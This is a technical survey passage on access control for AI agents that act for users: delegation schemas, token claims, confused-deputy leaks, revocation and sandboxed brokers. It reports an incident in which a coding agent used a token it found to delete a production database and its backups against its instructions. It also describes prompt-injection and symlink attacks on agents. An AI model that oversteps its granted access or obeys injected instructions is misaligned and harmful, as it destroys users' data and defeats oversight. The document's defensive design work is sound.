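| Design | Set that must contain (op, o) |
|---|---|
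| Impersonation: the agent uses the user's identity | P(u) |
| Standing permissions: the agent has its own | P(a) |
| Intersection: the user and the agent must both qualify | P(u) ∩ P(a) |
| Task principal: the task holds the permissions | P(t), usually intersected with P(u) |

Impersonation is the easiest to build, because the agent can pass on the user's token. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, specifies that an impersonator is indistinguishable from the person it impersonates. The token can still have a short lifetime or cover only some operations, but a service that receives it will log the call as Alice's.

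AuthZed's *Agent authorization* warns against letting agents inherit all of a user's permissions. An agent preparing a competitive analysis for a chief executive would then also be able to fire employees and approve wire transfers. An agent asked to clear someone's schedule might cancel all of their customer meetings, which the user has permission to do but didn't want. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) describes a case at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, a coding agent doing routine work in a test environment found a token with broad permissions and used it to delete the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions without approval.

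Standing permissions let administrators limit an agent without changing anyone else's access, and the agent's actions appear in the log under its own name. They suit an agent that works for nobody in particular, such as one that compiles a nightly report, but work badly for a shared assistant. *RBAC Isn't Enough for AI Agents* (nate, 2026) describes an internal agent that touched files belonging to eight people in under a minute, on behalf of four requesters. If such an agent relies on its own permissions alone, it needs access to everything that any of its requesters may access, which recreates the confused deputy problem.

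The intersection design prevents this. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) demonstrates it with a user from the finance and administration departments and a summarizing agent that may handle finance and engineering documents. The user can open three of the five sample documents directly, but only two through the agent: the finance report and a public summary. A different agent with access to every department still can't show this user a personnel document. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* applies the same rule to any application that acts for a signed-in user.

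A task principal is narrower still, because its permissions cover one piece of work and end when that work is done. Alice's request for a summary of the design document might create a task that can read that document and nothing else.

### The same request in three models

Suppose the company chooses the intersection design, and the assistant asks to read the design document for Alice.

In role-based access control, a session has only one user, so the decision point performs the role check twice and allows the call only if both checks succeed. Alice holds `x-viewer`. The assistant, which also serves Bob, gets a new role:

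```
alice:      x-viewer          read documents in project-x
assistant:  assistant-reader  read documents in project-x and payroll
```

Alice's role and the assistant's role both permit reading the design document. Only the assistant's role permits reading the salary file, so the assistant cannot read it on Alice's behalf.

WorkOS's *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which an administrator sets the maximum permissions for each kind of agent. For example, a sales agent may at most read customer records and send email. If a vice president who can also change records and billing starts it, the session still gets only those two permissions. If a support employee who can only read records starts it, the session can only read them. These permissions don't identify particular customers, so WorkOS tells developers to check access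 to individual records separately.

The role-based system can log Alice, the assistant and the role that qualified each of them. An auditor can tell from this log that both had permission, but not that Alice had asked the assistant to act for her.

An attribute-based rule can test for that as well. In this Cedar rule, `context.agent` refers to a stored record of the agent with attributes of its own, and `area` is a label that the file server gives each document:

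```
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"read_document",
  resource is Document
)
when {
  principal.areas.contains(resource.area) &&
  context.agent.areas.contains(resource.area) &&
  principal.delegates.contains(context.agent)
};
```

The rule allows the call because the design document's area, `project-x`, is in both Alice's list and the assistant's, and Alice has listed the assistant as a delegate.

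Alice also needs a rule for opening documents herself, and it must match only requests made directly by a person. Otherwise it would also match the assistant's requests, and Alice's permission alone would be enough to allow them, because Cedar allows a call if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does.

The log of an attribute-based decision can contain the user's and the agent's identities, the rule that matched and the values it tested. The system has to save those values when it makes the decision, because Alice's areas may change before an auditor reads the log. The saved values don't show why she had access to project X.

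In relationship-based access control, the smallest change is to accept agents wherever the schema accepts users. The `viewer` line for folders and documents becomes:

`define viewer: [user, agent, group#member] or owner or viewer from parent`

The company then stores the tuple `folder:project-x#viewer@agent:assistant` and runs two checks:

```
(user:alice,      viewer, document:design)
    alice → x-team → project-x → designs → design
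(agent:assistant, viewer, document:design)
    assistant → project-x → designs → design
```

OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* recommends sending such a pair as a batch check, which puts several checks in one request. The application must then require both results to be true. The paths give an auditor more detail than the other two models do, since they show that Alice had access through the project team. But a check returns only true or false, so someone has to reconstruct the paths from the tuples that existed at the time.

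A plain `and` in the schema can't intersect a user's permissions with an agent's, because it intersects sets of subjects. Alice is in the set of permitted users and the assistant is in the set of permitted agents, but no subject is in both. The schema needs a relation that connects the two. A developer who posts as y in SpiceDB's community forum considered using `and` for "personas", which must never have access that their user lacks. The developer's application was querying the permissions of the user and the persona separately and intersecting the results.

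### Two identities in one token

The access token usually carries both the user's and the agent's identities to the enforcement point. In the token format that Jones and colleagues use, the `sub` claim identifies the subject and the `act` claim identifies the actor, the party currently using the subject's authority. A service should consider both when it makes an access decision.

Issuers disagree about which token claim identifies the user and which identifies the agent. Auth0's *Agents as Principal* follows the example in the standard, while WorkOS and Red Hat swap the two. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* describes a custom arrangement that uses a different name for the user's claim.

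| Source | Agent's identity | User's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | `act.sub` | `sub` |
| Auth0 | `act.sub` | `sub` |
| WorkOS | `sub` | `act.sub` |
| Red Hat | `sub` | `act.sub` |
| AWS, with its Cognito login service | `sub` | `onBehalfOf` |

These differences can cause errors when a company combines products. For example, nate publishes gateway code that reads the user for an OpenFGA check from the token's `sub` claim. With an Auth0 token, the code would check Alice. With a WorkOS token, it would look up the assistant's identifier as if it were a user's, find no relationships and deny the call. Denying the call is safe, but a developer might fix the error by giving the assistant's identifier access to the documents. Decisions would then no longer depend on Alice's access. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards provide the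 parts but no consistent way to represent delegated actors, and proposes one.

A shared agent also has to update the user's identity with each request. Databricks' *Deploy an agent using on-behalf-of-user authorization* tells developers to set up the user's access in the function that answers requests rather than at startup, because the user is unknown until a request arrives.

### When two users delegate to one agent

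Suppose the company wants to avoid giving the assistant any standing access to folders. It instead stores who has delegated to the assistant, and the schema lets an agent read whatever is in a folder that one of its delegators owns:

```
type agent

type user
  relations
    define delegate: [agent]

type folder
  relations
    define owner: [user]
    define agent_viewer: delegate from owner

type document
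  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define agent_viewer: agent_viewer from parent
```

Alice and Bob both delegate to the assistant, and Bob owns the payroll folder:

```
user:alice#delegate@agent:assistant
user:bob#delegate@agent:assistant
folder:payroll#owner@user:bob
document:salaries#parent@folder:payroll
```

Alice now asks what her colleagues earn. The model calls `read_document` on the salary file, and the enforcement point sends the check (`agent:assistant`, `agent_viewer`, `document:salaries`):

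1. The salary file's parent is `folder:payroll`.
2. The folder's owner is Bob.
3. Bob's delegates include the assistant, so the check returns true.

Alice gets the salaries, although every tuple is correct and the assistant has no access to payroll except through Bob. The path doesn't include Alice because the check never mentioned her. It asked whether any user v exists such that

v has delegated to the assistant, and v owns the folder.

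The assistant can therefore read everything Alice owns and everything Bob owns, whichever of them it is serving. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, which Surapani and colleagues attribute to the program's inability to determine which of its authorities applies.

*Authorization Patterns for Agentic Workflows* recommends a rule of this kind, under which a calendar assistant can access a calendar if it acts for Alice and Alice owns the calendar. The rule is safe in that example because Alice and Bob each have their own assistant, but it would be unsafe if they shared one.

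One fix is to check the user's access as well. The enforcement point takes Alice's identity from the token and sends a second check for (`user:alice`, `viewer`, `document:salaries`), which returns false. With this check, the assistant can no longer give Alice anything she couldn't open herself.

The two checks can still allow more than Alice delegated. Suppose users can choose which folders to delegate, and Alice and Bob can both view the legal folder. Bob lets the assistant read it, but Alice doesn't. When the assistant requests a legal document for Alice, her check succeeds because she can view the folder, and the assistant's check succeeds because of Bob's grant. If D(u) is what user u has delegated, the checks allow

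P(Alice) ∩ (D(Alice) ∪ D(Bob)),

when the company wanted P(Alice) ∩ D(Alice).

To close this gap, the company must assign the grants to a principal that belongs to one user. It could create `agent:assistant-alice` and `agent:assistant-bob`, which run the same software but have separate permissions. WorkOS creates a separate instance of an agent for each user it serves. The principal can also be a session or task that belongs to one user. AWS likewise stores credentials for outside services separately for each combination of agent and user, so an agent serving Alice can't retrieve Bob's.

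A contextual tuple can also connect the user and the agent within a single check. Here the schema records the users who have delegated to each agent, and the document has a relation for the agent making the current call:

```
type agent
  relations
    define delegator: [user]

type document
  relations
    define calling_agent: [agent]
    define viewer: [user]
    define view_by_agent: viewer and delegator from calling_agent
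```

For the design document, the enforcement point checks (`user:alice`, `view_by_agent`, `document:design`) and sends the contextual tuple `document:design#calling_agent@agent:assistant`. The `and` works this time because both sets contain users, those who can view the document and those who have delegated to the assistant. Alice is in both sets, so the check passes. She can't view the salary file, so a check on that file fails regardless of what Bob has delegated. However, Alice can delegate only all of her viewing rights or none in this version, so a narrower grant still needs its own principal.

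### Answers that several people read

Checking each tool call correctly doesn't fully separate the users of a shared assistant. The assistant might read the salary file for Bob, who is allowed to see it, save the figures in long-term memory and repeat them to Alice a week later without calling a tool. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one person, found that shared memory also lets one user's messages change how an assistant later behaves for another. A shared assistant therefore needs separate memory for each user, or a permission check whenever it retrieves a memory.

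Group chats are harder because one answer reaches many people. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer can see salary data but not everyone in the channel can, and no standard method exists for limiting the agent to what they all may see. The rule itself is simple to state. If C is the set of people in the channel, the agent should use only information in

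⋂ P(u), taken over every u in C.

In a channel with 50 members, checking each member's access could take 50 queries per document. A relationship engine could instead list the document's viewers and compare them with the channel's members. Neither method accounts for people who join later and read old messages. The set of documents that every member can view also shrinks as the channel grows, so in a company-wide channel it may contain little more than public documents.

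### OpenFGA's task-based model

OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* makes the task a subject. An agent starts with no permissions, and when a task begins, the application writes tuples for the tools it needs. Adapted to the company's chat tool, the basic schema is:

```
type task

type tool
  relations
    define can_call: [task, task:*]

type channel
  relations
    define tool: [tool]
    define can_post: [task] or can_call from tool
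```

OpenFGA's own version has a type, `tool_resource`, for any target of a tool, such as a chat channel. To let a task post to any channel, the application writes a tuple on the tool `post_message`. To restrict a task to the project X channel, it writes the tuple on that channel instead. A tuple with the subject `task:*` makes a harmless tool, such as one that lists channels, available to every task. The company doesn't have to store a tuple connecting each channel to its tool, because the enforcement point can send it as a contextual tuple.

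A grant can also last longer than one task. The extended schema has sessions and agents, and the application links each task to its session and agent when it creates the task. The user's answer to a permission prompt then determines the subject of the new tuple:

| The user allows the tool | Subject of the tuple |
|---|---|
| For this task | `task:81` |
| For this session | `session:12#task`, every task in the session |
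| Always | `agent:assistant#task`, every task the agent ever runs |

The last option is risky for a shared assistant. If Bob clicks "always allow" for `post_message`, the resulting tuple also covers tasks that Alice starts. A separate check on Alice would stop the assistant from posting where she can't, but the assistant could still post in her name without ever asking her. Giving each user a separate agent identity also avoids this problem.

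These schemas check the task but not whether the right agent is running it. Another agent that learned the identifier `task:81` could use its permissions. OpenFGA prevents this with an intersection. In this equivalent schema, `runs` records which tasks belong to an agent:

```
type tool
  relations
    define can_call: [task] and runs from calling_agent
    define calling_agent: [agent]

type agent
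  relations
    define runs: [task]
```

The check (`task:81`, `can_call`, `tool:read_document`) now needs a contextual tuple that names the calling agent. It returns true only if task 81 has permission to call the tool and belongs to that agent. If the experimental agent presents task 81, the check returns false. The `calling_agent` tuple should always be contextual, because a stored one would count in every check.

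In OpenFGA's example for a project-management application, a project's `can_read` permission covers the organization's members and any task with a `read` grant. A check on the task shows only that someone wrote the grant. It doesn't test the user's own access, so OpenFGA tells developers to check that separately. The user check also limits the damage from a mistaken grant. If the component that interprets Alice's request gives her task access to a salary file she isn't allowed to read, the check on Alice still fails.

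Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* presents a similar schema that also records the user who started the task as its `initiator`. The task's `assignee` is an agent. The relation that grants tool access doesn't test the initiator, so Auth0's sample code checks the initiator first. In the example, Carla asks a scheduling agent to arrange a meeting, and the code confirms that she started the task before checking whether `agent:scheduler` can call the calendar tool.

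That last check names the agent rather than the task, so it has the same flaw as the payroll example. Suppose the scheduler is also running a task for Dan that includes the chat tool. During Carla's task, an injected instruction tells the agent to send a chat message. The check on the initiator succeeds because Carla started her task, and the check (`agent:scheduler`, `can_call`, `tool:slack_send_message`) succeeds through Dan's task. The sample code works as described when the agent runs one task at a time, but a shared agent that runs several tasks at once needs a check that names the task.

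Combining the two approaches covers all the parties. For Alice's summary, the application stores three tuples:

```
task:81#initiator@user:alice
task:81#assignee@agent:assistant
document:design#read@task:81
```

When the assistant requests the document, the enforcement point can send four checks in one batch and require all of them to be true:

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| (`user:alice`, `initiator`, `task:81`) | Using another user's task |
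| (`agent:assistant`, `assignee`, `task:81`) | Use of the task by another agent |
| (`task:81`, `read`, `document:design`) | Reading documents outside the task |
| (`user:alice`, `viewer`, `document:design`) | Exceeding Alice's own access |

A log of these checks will show who asked, which agent acted, for which task and on which document. The user, agent and task identifiers must come from the application's records or from the token. If the model could supply the task identifier as an argument, it might name one of Alice's other tasks with the same assistant, and all four checks could still succeed.

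When the task ends, the application deletes the task's tuples. Auth0 warns that the permissions stay in place if the deletion fails, so the code has to handle that error. An expiry condition on each grant is a second safeguard, because the grant lapses even if nobody deletes it.

### Agents as ordinary subjects

AuthZed proposes a smaller change in *Policy Engines Don't Work for AI Authorization. Here's Why* (2026). A SpiceDB schema needs one new line, `definition agent {}`, after which any relation can accept agents:

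`relation shared_with: user | agent`

AuthZed expects people to treat agents increasingly like colleagues, sharing documents with them and adding them to teams, and this design suits that well. Bob could share a folder with an agent through the same screen he uses to share it with Alice, and could remove the agent without affecting anyone else. Reverse queries would list the agent among those with access. OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* takes the same approach. In its example, a single tuple makes a bot a member of a project, which lets it read every issue in the project. A tuple can instead assign the bot one issue, which it may then edit.

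Agents can also acquire permissions that the schema's designers intended for people. In OpenFGA's example, the person who reports an issue may delete it. The updated schema lets an agent be a reporter too, so a bot that files issues can delete the ones it has filed. That may be acceptable, but nobody had to decide it explicitly. For such cases, AuthZed suggests a stricter schema that allows only users to have the delete permission. Microsoft enforces a similar limit in Entra, its identity service, where administrators can't give an agent the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator.

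Adding agents as subjects also doesn't solve the two-subject problem, because a check on `agent:assistant` covers only what has been shared with the assistant, not the permissions of the person it is serving. According to OpenFGA, this pattern sets an agent's general limits, which task grants can then narrow. AuthZed's two articles don't describe an equivalent task model, though SpiceDB can represent tasks as subjects, just as it represents agents.

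AuthZed also objects to the intersection design because an agent whose access depends on a particular person can stop working when that person changes jobs or leaves. The objection is strong for work that belongs to the company. If Alice set up an agent that handles customer requests every night, it should probably keep running after she moves to another department. The objection doesn't apply to the summary she asked for this morning, because the assistant should stop working on that if she loses access to project X. Red Hat's demonstration denies every request that isn't made on behalf of a user, which suits the summary but would block the nightly work.

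AuthZed, which sells authorization software, concludes that impersonation is the easiest design, a separate identity with narrow permissions is the most secure, and giving the agent a limited set of the user's permissions offers the best balance for accountability. Its security ranking assumes that the agent has one narrow job. An agent with its own identity that answers questions for the whole company can't have narrow permissions, so each call also needs a check on the person who asked.

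## Passing authority from agent to agent

An agent often splits its work among other agents. Suppose Alice can view project X's documents and edit its code repository. She asks a planning agent to fix a bug described in the design document. The planner gives the document to a reading agent and the code change to a coding agent. The call that changes the repository then comes from an agent Alice has never dealt with, and the decision point has to trace that call back to her.

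That connection is easy to lose. Surapani and colleagues describe a planner that passes on only part of the user's task, after which the second agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies its software but not the user. Authority also tends to pass down whole, so an agent asked only for a summary may receive permission to edit. The remedy is attenuation, the rule that authority passed on may shrink but never grow. If S(p) is what principal p may do for this task, then

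S(coder) ⊆ S(planner) ⊆ P(Alice).

Ordinary faults can break this rule without an attacker. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports one such fault on a production platform. When a gateway failed to tie a session to its workspace, it silently fell back to a wider, global context. The fix was to reject the request instead.

### A chain in roles, attributes and a graph

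In a role-based system, Alice can pass on a role. *A rule-based framework for role-based delegation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu) describes a model in which users delegate roles over several steps. The planner could give the reader `x-viewer`, but the reader needs only one of the documents that role covers. *PBDM* (Zhang, Oh and Sandhu, 2003) addresses this problem by letting users delegate part of a role's permissions. Either way, the system must also record who delegated to whom, because the ordinary role assignment shows only that the reader holds a role.

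An attribute-based system can take the chain from the access token. The reader's token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "reader", "act": { "sub": "planner" } }
}
```

The inner `act` claim names the agent before the current one, but under IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020), services must ignore earlier actors when they make access decisions. The server that issues the tokens must therefore narrow their scope at each exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for validating the whole path.

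Attribute policies can also describe delegation. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Administration and Delegation Profile Version 1.0* does this for XACML, an older policy language. An earlier design let a policy restrict who could delegate further down the chain. According to a message on the OASIS mailing list, evaluation under that design might require trying every ordering of the policies, roughly n! orderings for n policies, or 3.6 million for ten. The designers dropped those restrictions and instead tested each link against the access being requested. A participant in OASIS's *Reactivating the Admin & Delegation discussion* notes that a maximum chain length still makes the result depend on the delegation path.

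A relationship graph needs one tuple per link:

```
user:alice#delegatee@agent:planner
agent:planner#delegatee@agent:reader
agent:planner#delegatee@agent:coder
```

In relationship-based access control, one recursive definition covers delegation chains of any length, and deleting a tuple revokes any authority that depended on it. Cedar's `in` operator can approximate this, but the check then consists mostly of following a graph, which relationship engines already do.

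### The Ibrahim–Li overlay

Ibrahim and Li develop this recursion into a full set of rules for agents. They distinguish six types of delegation:

| Type | Limit on the agent | How the framework handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None beyond the delegator's own permissions | A plain tuple |
| Scoped | Some of the delegator's actions or resources | A scope, such as one project |
| Conditional | Only in stated circumstances | A condition on the tuple |
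| Depth-bounded | At most K onward delegations | A separate relation for each level |
| Temporal | Only during a stated period | A condition that tests the time |
| Group | Several people must approve | A check before anyone writes the tuple |

Their schema records delegations, sessions and scopes. A session is a running instance of an agent, and a scope is an area such as a project or department. This version shortens some names and leaves out the conditions:

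```
type user
  relations
    define delegatee: [agent]
    define acts_for_me: delegatee or acts_for_me from delegatee

type agent
  relations
    define delegatee: [agent]
    define acts_for_me: delegatee or acts_for_me from delegatee

type session
  relations
    define actor: [agent]

type scope
  relations
    define parent: [scope]
    define holder: [session]
    define agents: actor from holder or agents from parent

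type folder
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define in_scope: [scope]
    define viewer: [user]
    define human_viewer: viewer or human_viewer from parent
    define agents_in_scope: agents from in_scope
    define chain_agents: acts_for_me from viewer or chain_agents from parent
    define can_view: human_viewer or (agents_in_scope and chain_agents)
```

The last line contains the main rule. A person needs ordinary access, while an agent needs both a delegation chain from someone with access and an active session in the folder's scope. Suppose Alice is a direct viewer of the project X folder, and the company adds these tuples to the delegations above:

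```
session:s7#actor@agent:reader
scope:project-x#holder@session:s7
folder:project-x#in_scope@scope:project-x
folder:project-x#viewer@user:alice
```

The check (`agent:reader`, `can_view`, `folder:project-x`) goes as follows:

1. The reader is not a person, so `human_viewer` doesn't include it.
2. The folder is in the scope `project-x`, where the reader has session `s7`.
3. Alice can view the folder. She delegated to the planner, which delegated to the reader.
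4. Both requirements hold, so the check returns true.

If the session ends or Alice's delegation expires, the same check returns false.

A company can add these rules to a schema it already has. Ibrahim and Li define an operator that takes the existing schema and a list of permissions to extend to agents. It replaces each permission r with

r_new = r_old ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents with a chain from someone in r_old).

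The operator deletes nothing, and the part it adds contains only agents. Ibrahim and Li prove that every person therefore keeps exactly the access they had before.

### What the soundness theorem secures

Their main theorem concerns the agents. If agent a has permission r on object o, then some person u exists such that:

- u has permission r on o under the original schema
- a valid chain of delegations leads from u to a
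- a has an active session in a scope that covers o

The proof follows from the formula for r_new. Agents are a new type, so none can be in r_old, and any agent with the permission must be in the intersection. Membership in the first set establishes the session, and membership in the second establishes a chain that leads back to a person.

The theorem has six conditions. The names and types that the operator adds must be new to the schema, and no existing principal may count as an agent. Chains must start from people, and those people must hold the original permission. The definitions must not loop. Finally, if the agent rule passes a permission down from folder to subfolder, the human rule must do so too. This last condition is easy to break. If the company marks a subfolder as confidential so that viewers of the parent folder can't open it, the overlay's `chain_agents` relation would still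 reach the subfolder, and Alice's agent could read documents that she can't.

Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the access traces back to some authorized person, not necessarily the one asking. Suppose Bob has also delegated to the planner, and the reader is running a session for him in the payroll scope. Alice now asks about salaries. The check tests whether `agent:reader` can access the payroll folder, and Bob satisfies all three parts of the theorem, so Alice gets the figures. The chain has mixed two users' authority, just as a single shared assistant can.

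Ibrahim and Li describe a session as an agent acting under a specific delegation, which suggests that sessions should prevent this. But their published schema records only a session's `actor` and doesn't tie the session to one delegator. Adding a `delegator` field wouldn't be enough, because the `and` in `can_view` compares two sets of agents without checking whose authority put each agent in its set.

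The enforcement point can name Alice explicitly by sending three checks and requiring all of them to be true:

| Check | Result for the payroll folder |
|---|---|
| (`user:alice`, `can_view`, `folder:payroll`) | false |
| (`agent:reader`, `acts_for_me`, `user:alice`) | true |
| (`agent:reader`, `agents_in_scope`, `folder:payroll`) | true |

This stops the leak, but the link from the planner to the reader still doesn't record whose task created it. If the planner brings in a translation agent for Bob, that agent can act for Alice too. Giving the planner a separate identity for each user or task prevents this.

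Separate checks also avoid a restriction on OpenFGA's `from` keyword. According to OpenFGA, the relation after `from` must hold direct assignments to specific objects, and can't accept groups or refer to another relation. The line `acts_for_me from viewer` therefore works only if the company stores each viewer individually. In Ibrahim and Li's example of a coding assistant, as in most companies, people also get access through groups, so OpenFGA would reject the line.

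### Making authority shrink

In the coding example, the planner lets one agent read documents and a different agent change the repository, so a malicious instruction in a document can't make the reading agent push code. This is the right design, but the published `delegatee` tuple doesn't name a permission, and the rules for viewing and editing follow the same tuples. If Alice can edit something in the reading agent's scope, that agent can edit it too.

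A condition on each tuple can add the missing limit:

```
condition covers(allowed: list<string>, action: string) {
  action in allowed
}
```

Alice's grant to the planner might allow `read` and `edit`, while the planner's grant to the reader allows only `read`. The enforcement point sends the requested action with each check. Because every link must allow the action, the reader can't widen its authority by writing a broader grant to another agent. If A(e) is the set of actions that link e allows, an agent may perform

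⋃ (over chains from Alice) ⋂ (over links e in the chain) A(e).

The union means that an agent with two chains gets whatever either one allows.

Scopes need similar care because the overlay checks only the session of the agent making the call. If the planner has a session in project X and the reader has one for the whole company, no check compares the two scopes. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of scope attenuation to future work.

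Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, makes the comparison part of the model. A scope consists of permitted resources R, action types A and data classifications D, plus a set X of prohibited combinations of actions. At each hop, a component outside the model combines the parent's scope with the limits for the new agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Each delegation can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but not the reverse. Each resource also has a score for the damage its misuse could cause, which counts against a budget. Muruaga proves that the resources within an agent's reach never increase along a chain, provided that each agent starts with only what remains of its parent's budget. The proof covers one chain at a time, so if the planner starts a reader and a coder, they need a shared count to prevent both from using the same remaining budget.

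Signed tokens can carry these limits between systems that don't share a permission store. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs a narrower token for the next. The verifier works back from the last token to the first, checking each token's signature, whether it has been revoked, and whether its limits fit within its parent's. The signatures keep agents from widening the original scope but don't show that it was right. Zhou and Zhang note that in some systems a language model helps choose that scope.

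### Limiting the length of a chain

A bound of K = 0 forbids an agent to delegate further, and K = 1 allows one more hop. For a small fixed K, the schema can list the levels instead of using recursion. With K = 1, the definition for users becomes

`define acts_for_me: delegatee or delegatee from delegatee`

This limit applies to everyone. To let Bob forbid onward delegation while Alice allows it, the schema can include a second relation, `final_delegatee`, which counts as a delegation but is never followed by the recursion. *AGENTCAP* sets the maximum with rules based on the types of the delegating and receiving agents.

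The engine's own depth limit is a poor substitute because it is meant to protect the server. AuthZed's *Cyclical Relationships and Traversal Limits* gives SpiceDB's default as 50 hops, after which a check returns an error. SpiceDB has no separate test for loops, so if the planner delegates to the reader and the reader delegates back, a check that doesn't find its subject first will go around the loop until it reaches the limit. AuthZed recommends checking for a loop before writing a relationship. Here, the application would check (`agent:reader`, `acts_for_me`, `agent:planner`) before letting the reader delegate to the planner, and refuse if the result is true.

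### What the overlay costs

Ibrahim and Li measured the overlay in OpenFGA on artificial data modeled on Google Drive and Slack. They built 13 pairs of datasets, each with the same people and resources, and added agents, sessions, scopes and delegations to one of the pair. Each run had 1,000 operations. With the overlay, a fifth of these were writes that delegated to an agent and opened a session for it. These are the results for the largest pair of each kind:

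| | Google Drive | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Tuples without the overlay | 766,600 | 373,300 |
| Tuples with the overlay | 786,300 | 386,700 |
| Median check without the overlay | 5.3 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Median check with the overlay | 6.8 ms | 4.5 ms |
| Mean check, compared with no overlay | 2.20 times | 2.16 times |
| Median write | 9.4 ms | 5.2 ms |

The median stayed under 7 ms throughout, a delay an agent's user would hardly notice. The mean more than doubled while the median rose by less than a third, so a minority of checks must have been much slower. The published results don't include the high percentiles a company would need to set a time limit on checks.

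The comparison also doesn't isolate how much the overlay slows things down. The runs without the overlay contained only checks, so some of the slowdown may come from the writes. The delegation chains extended at most two hops past the first agent, so the results provide little evidence about longer chains.

### Withdrawing one link

Suppose the planner and a support agent have both delegated authority to the reader, which has delegated authority to a translator. The planner then withdraws its delegation. The reader and the translator should keep working for the support agent, but a system that revokes all authority below the withdrawn delegation would stop them both.

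Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result. Let G be the delegation graph and reach(G) the agents that a valid chain connects to a trusted starting point. Revoking link e should remove

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

which are the agents whose every chain used e. In the example this set is empty, because the support agent's chain survives.

If the support agent withdraws its delegation at the same moment, both the reader and the translator should lose access. A system that works out the two revocations separately and merges the results would remove neither, because removing either link alone leaves both agents connected. In tests on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that merging missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The system should instead delete all the revoked links and then recompute who is still connected.

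Liu and colleagues also recorded delegations in 25 small LangGraph workflows and simulated 1,960 withdrawals. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link gave the correct result in 35.7% of cases. Revoking only within one organization was correct in 49.0%, and it always failed when an agent in another organization should have lost access. They designed these workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how often such errors occur in real systems. Shared agents seem common, though, since 31 of 47 workflow graphs from public LangGraph applications had an agent or step with more than one parent.

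A relationship engine handles revocation correctly without special code. Once someone deletes a `delegatee` tuple, a check on current data searches only the remaining links, though caching can delay the effect. VERA is for organizations that don't share a store. It issues signed evidence that identifies the agents that lost access and gives one surviving delegation chain for every other agent. Verifying the evidence took about half a second for 2,000 agents, but a system does this once per revocation rather than on every call.

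The formula keeps an agent active as long as any one chain survives. That is wrong for an action that needs two approvals, because losing either approval should stop the action. When an agent serves several people, a system also needs to compute reach(G) separately for each one, with that person as the only starting point. Then, if Alice withdraws her delegation while Bob's remains, the reader stays active for Bob but loses all authority to act for Alice.

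## Arguments, history and purpose: facts that all three models struggle to use

A permission check on `read_document(doc)` is easy to set up because one argument names one document. Many other tools have no such argument. The shell command `grep -r salary .` reads every file in the current folder and its subfolders. A database query can join the customer table to the payroll table, and a click on "Confirm" might book a flight or delete an account. Before any of the three models can apply a rule, someone has to work out which resources the call will affect. A mistake at this step can lead to a wrong decision even if the rule is correct.

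### Working out what a call affects

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) requires each application to arrange its resources in a hierarchy, such as the years, months and days of a calendar, and to define actions such as read, write and create. The application also supplies a function that takes a tool's name and argument values and returns the permissions the call needs. A second function compares a needed permission with one the agent holds and returns whatever is still missing.

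Suppose Alice has let the assistant read her calendar for January 2026, and it requests her events from January 1 to February 15:

1. The permission function returns read access to January and February. It could list the 46 days instead, but developers may round up to whole months.
2. Alice's grant covers January, so February remains.
3. No other grant covers February, so AC4A denies the call and reports what is missing.

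A web page can contain thousands of elements, so AC4A uses a configuration file that links only the sensitive ones to permissions. It hides these elements from the agent unless the agent has permission to see them. Elements that the file doesn't mention stay visible, so a redesign of the page can expose something that the file used to protect.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe site and on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the calls and page elements outside the agent's permissions, but Sharma and Grossman chose the scenarios and measured no error rates. They consider writing and maintaining the mappings the biggest practical limitation. Their calendar example checks the tool's name for words such as "create" or "edit" and treats every other call as a read, so an agent with only read permission could use a tool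 called `delete_event` if the calendar added one.

### When a name leads to something else

Even a correct mapping can fail if the resource's name is misleading. Suppose a coding agent is allowed to read `config.txt`, but that file is a symbolic link to `.env`, where the project keeps its passwords. The decision point approves `config.txt`, and the operating system opens `.env`. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) cites a case in which six coding assistants wrote through such a link to a file in the user's home directory, while their approval dialogs showed only the link's name.

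Commey's system, ZTAC, runs the agent in a sandbox that can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker. When the agent asks to read a file, the broker:

1. follows any links to the actual file and records the number that identifies it in the file system
2. applies the policy to that file rather than to the name in the request
3. opens the file without following links, and refuses if its number differs from the recorded one.

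The last step guards against another program replacing a folder with a link after the decision. Such a swap worked in all 10 trials when Commey removed both this defense and an overlapping one, but never when either was in place.

The broker can't determine what a Python script will do from its arguments. It therefore runs the script in a second sandbox, generated from the same file rules, and the operating system blocks forbidden access when the script attempts it. A similar approach suits free-form database queries. The database determines which tables a query reads, so limiting the account to the customer table is usually more reliable than having a component try to interpret the query beforehand.

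Commey tested several designs on 74 scripted attacks:

| Design | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 |
| The same list, with a sandbox for commands | 56 |
| ZTAC | 2 |

ZTAC blocked 58 of the attacks and held 14 for a human reviewer. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with 8 approval prompts, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. One failure was a build that needed to start other programs, which ZTAC forbids.

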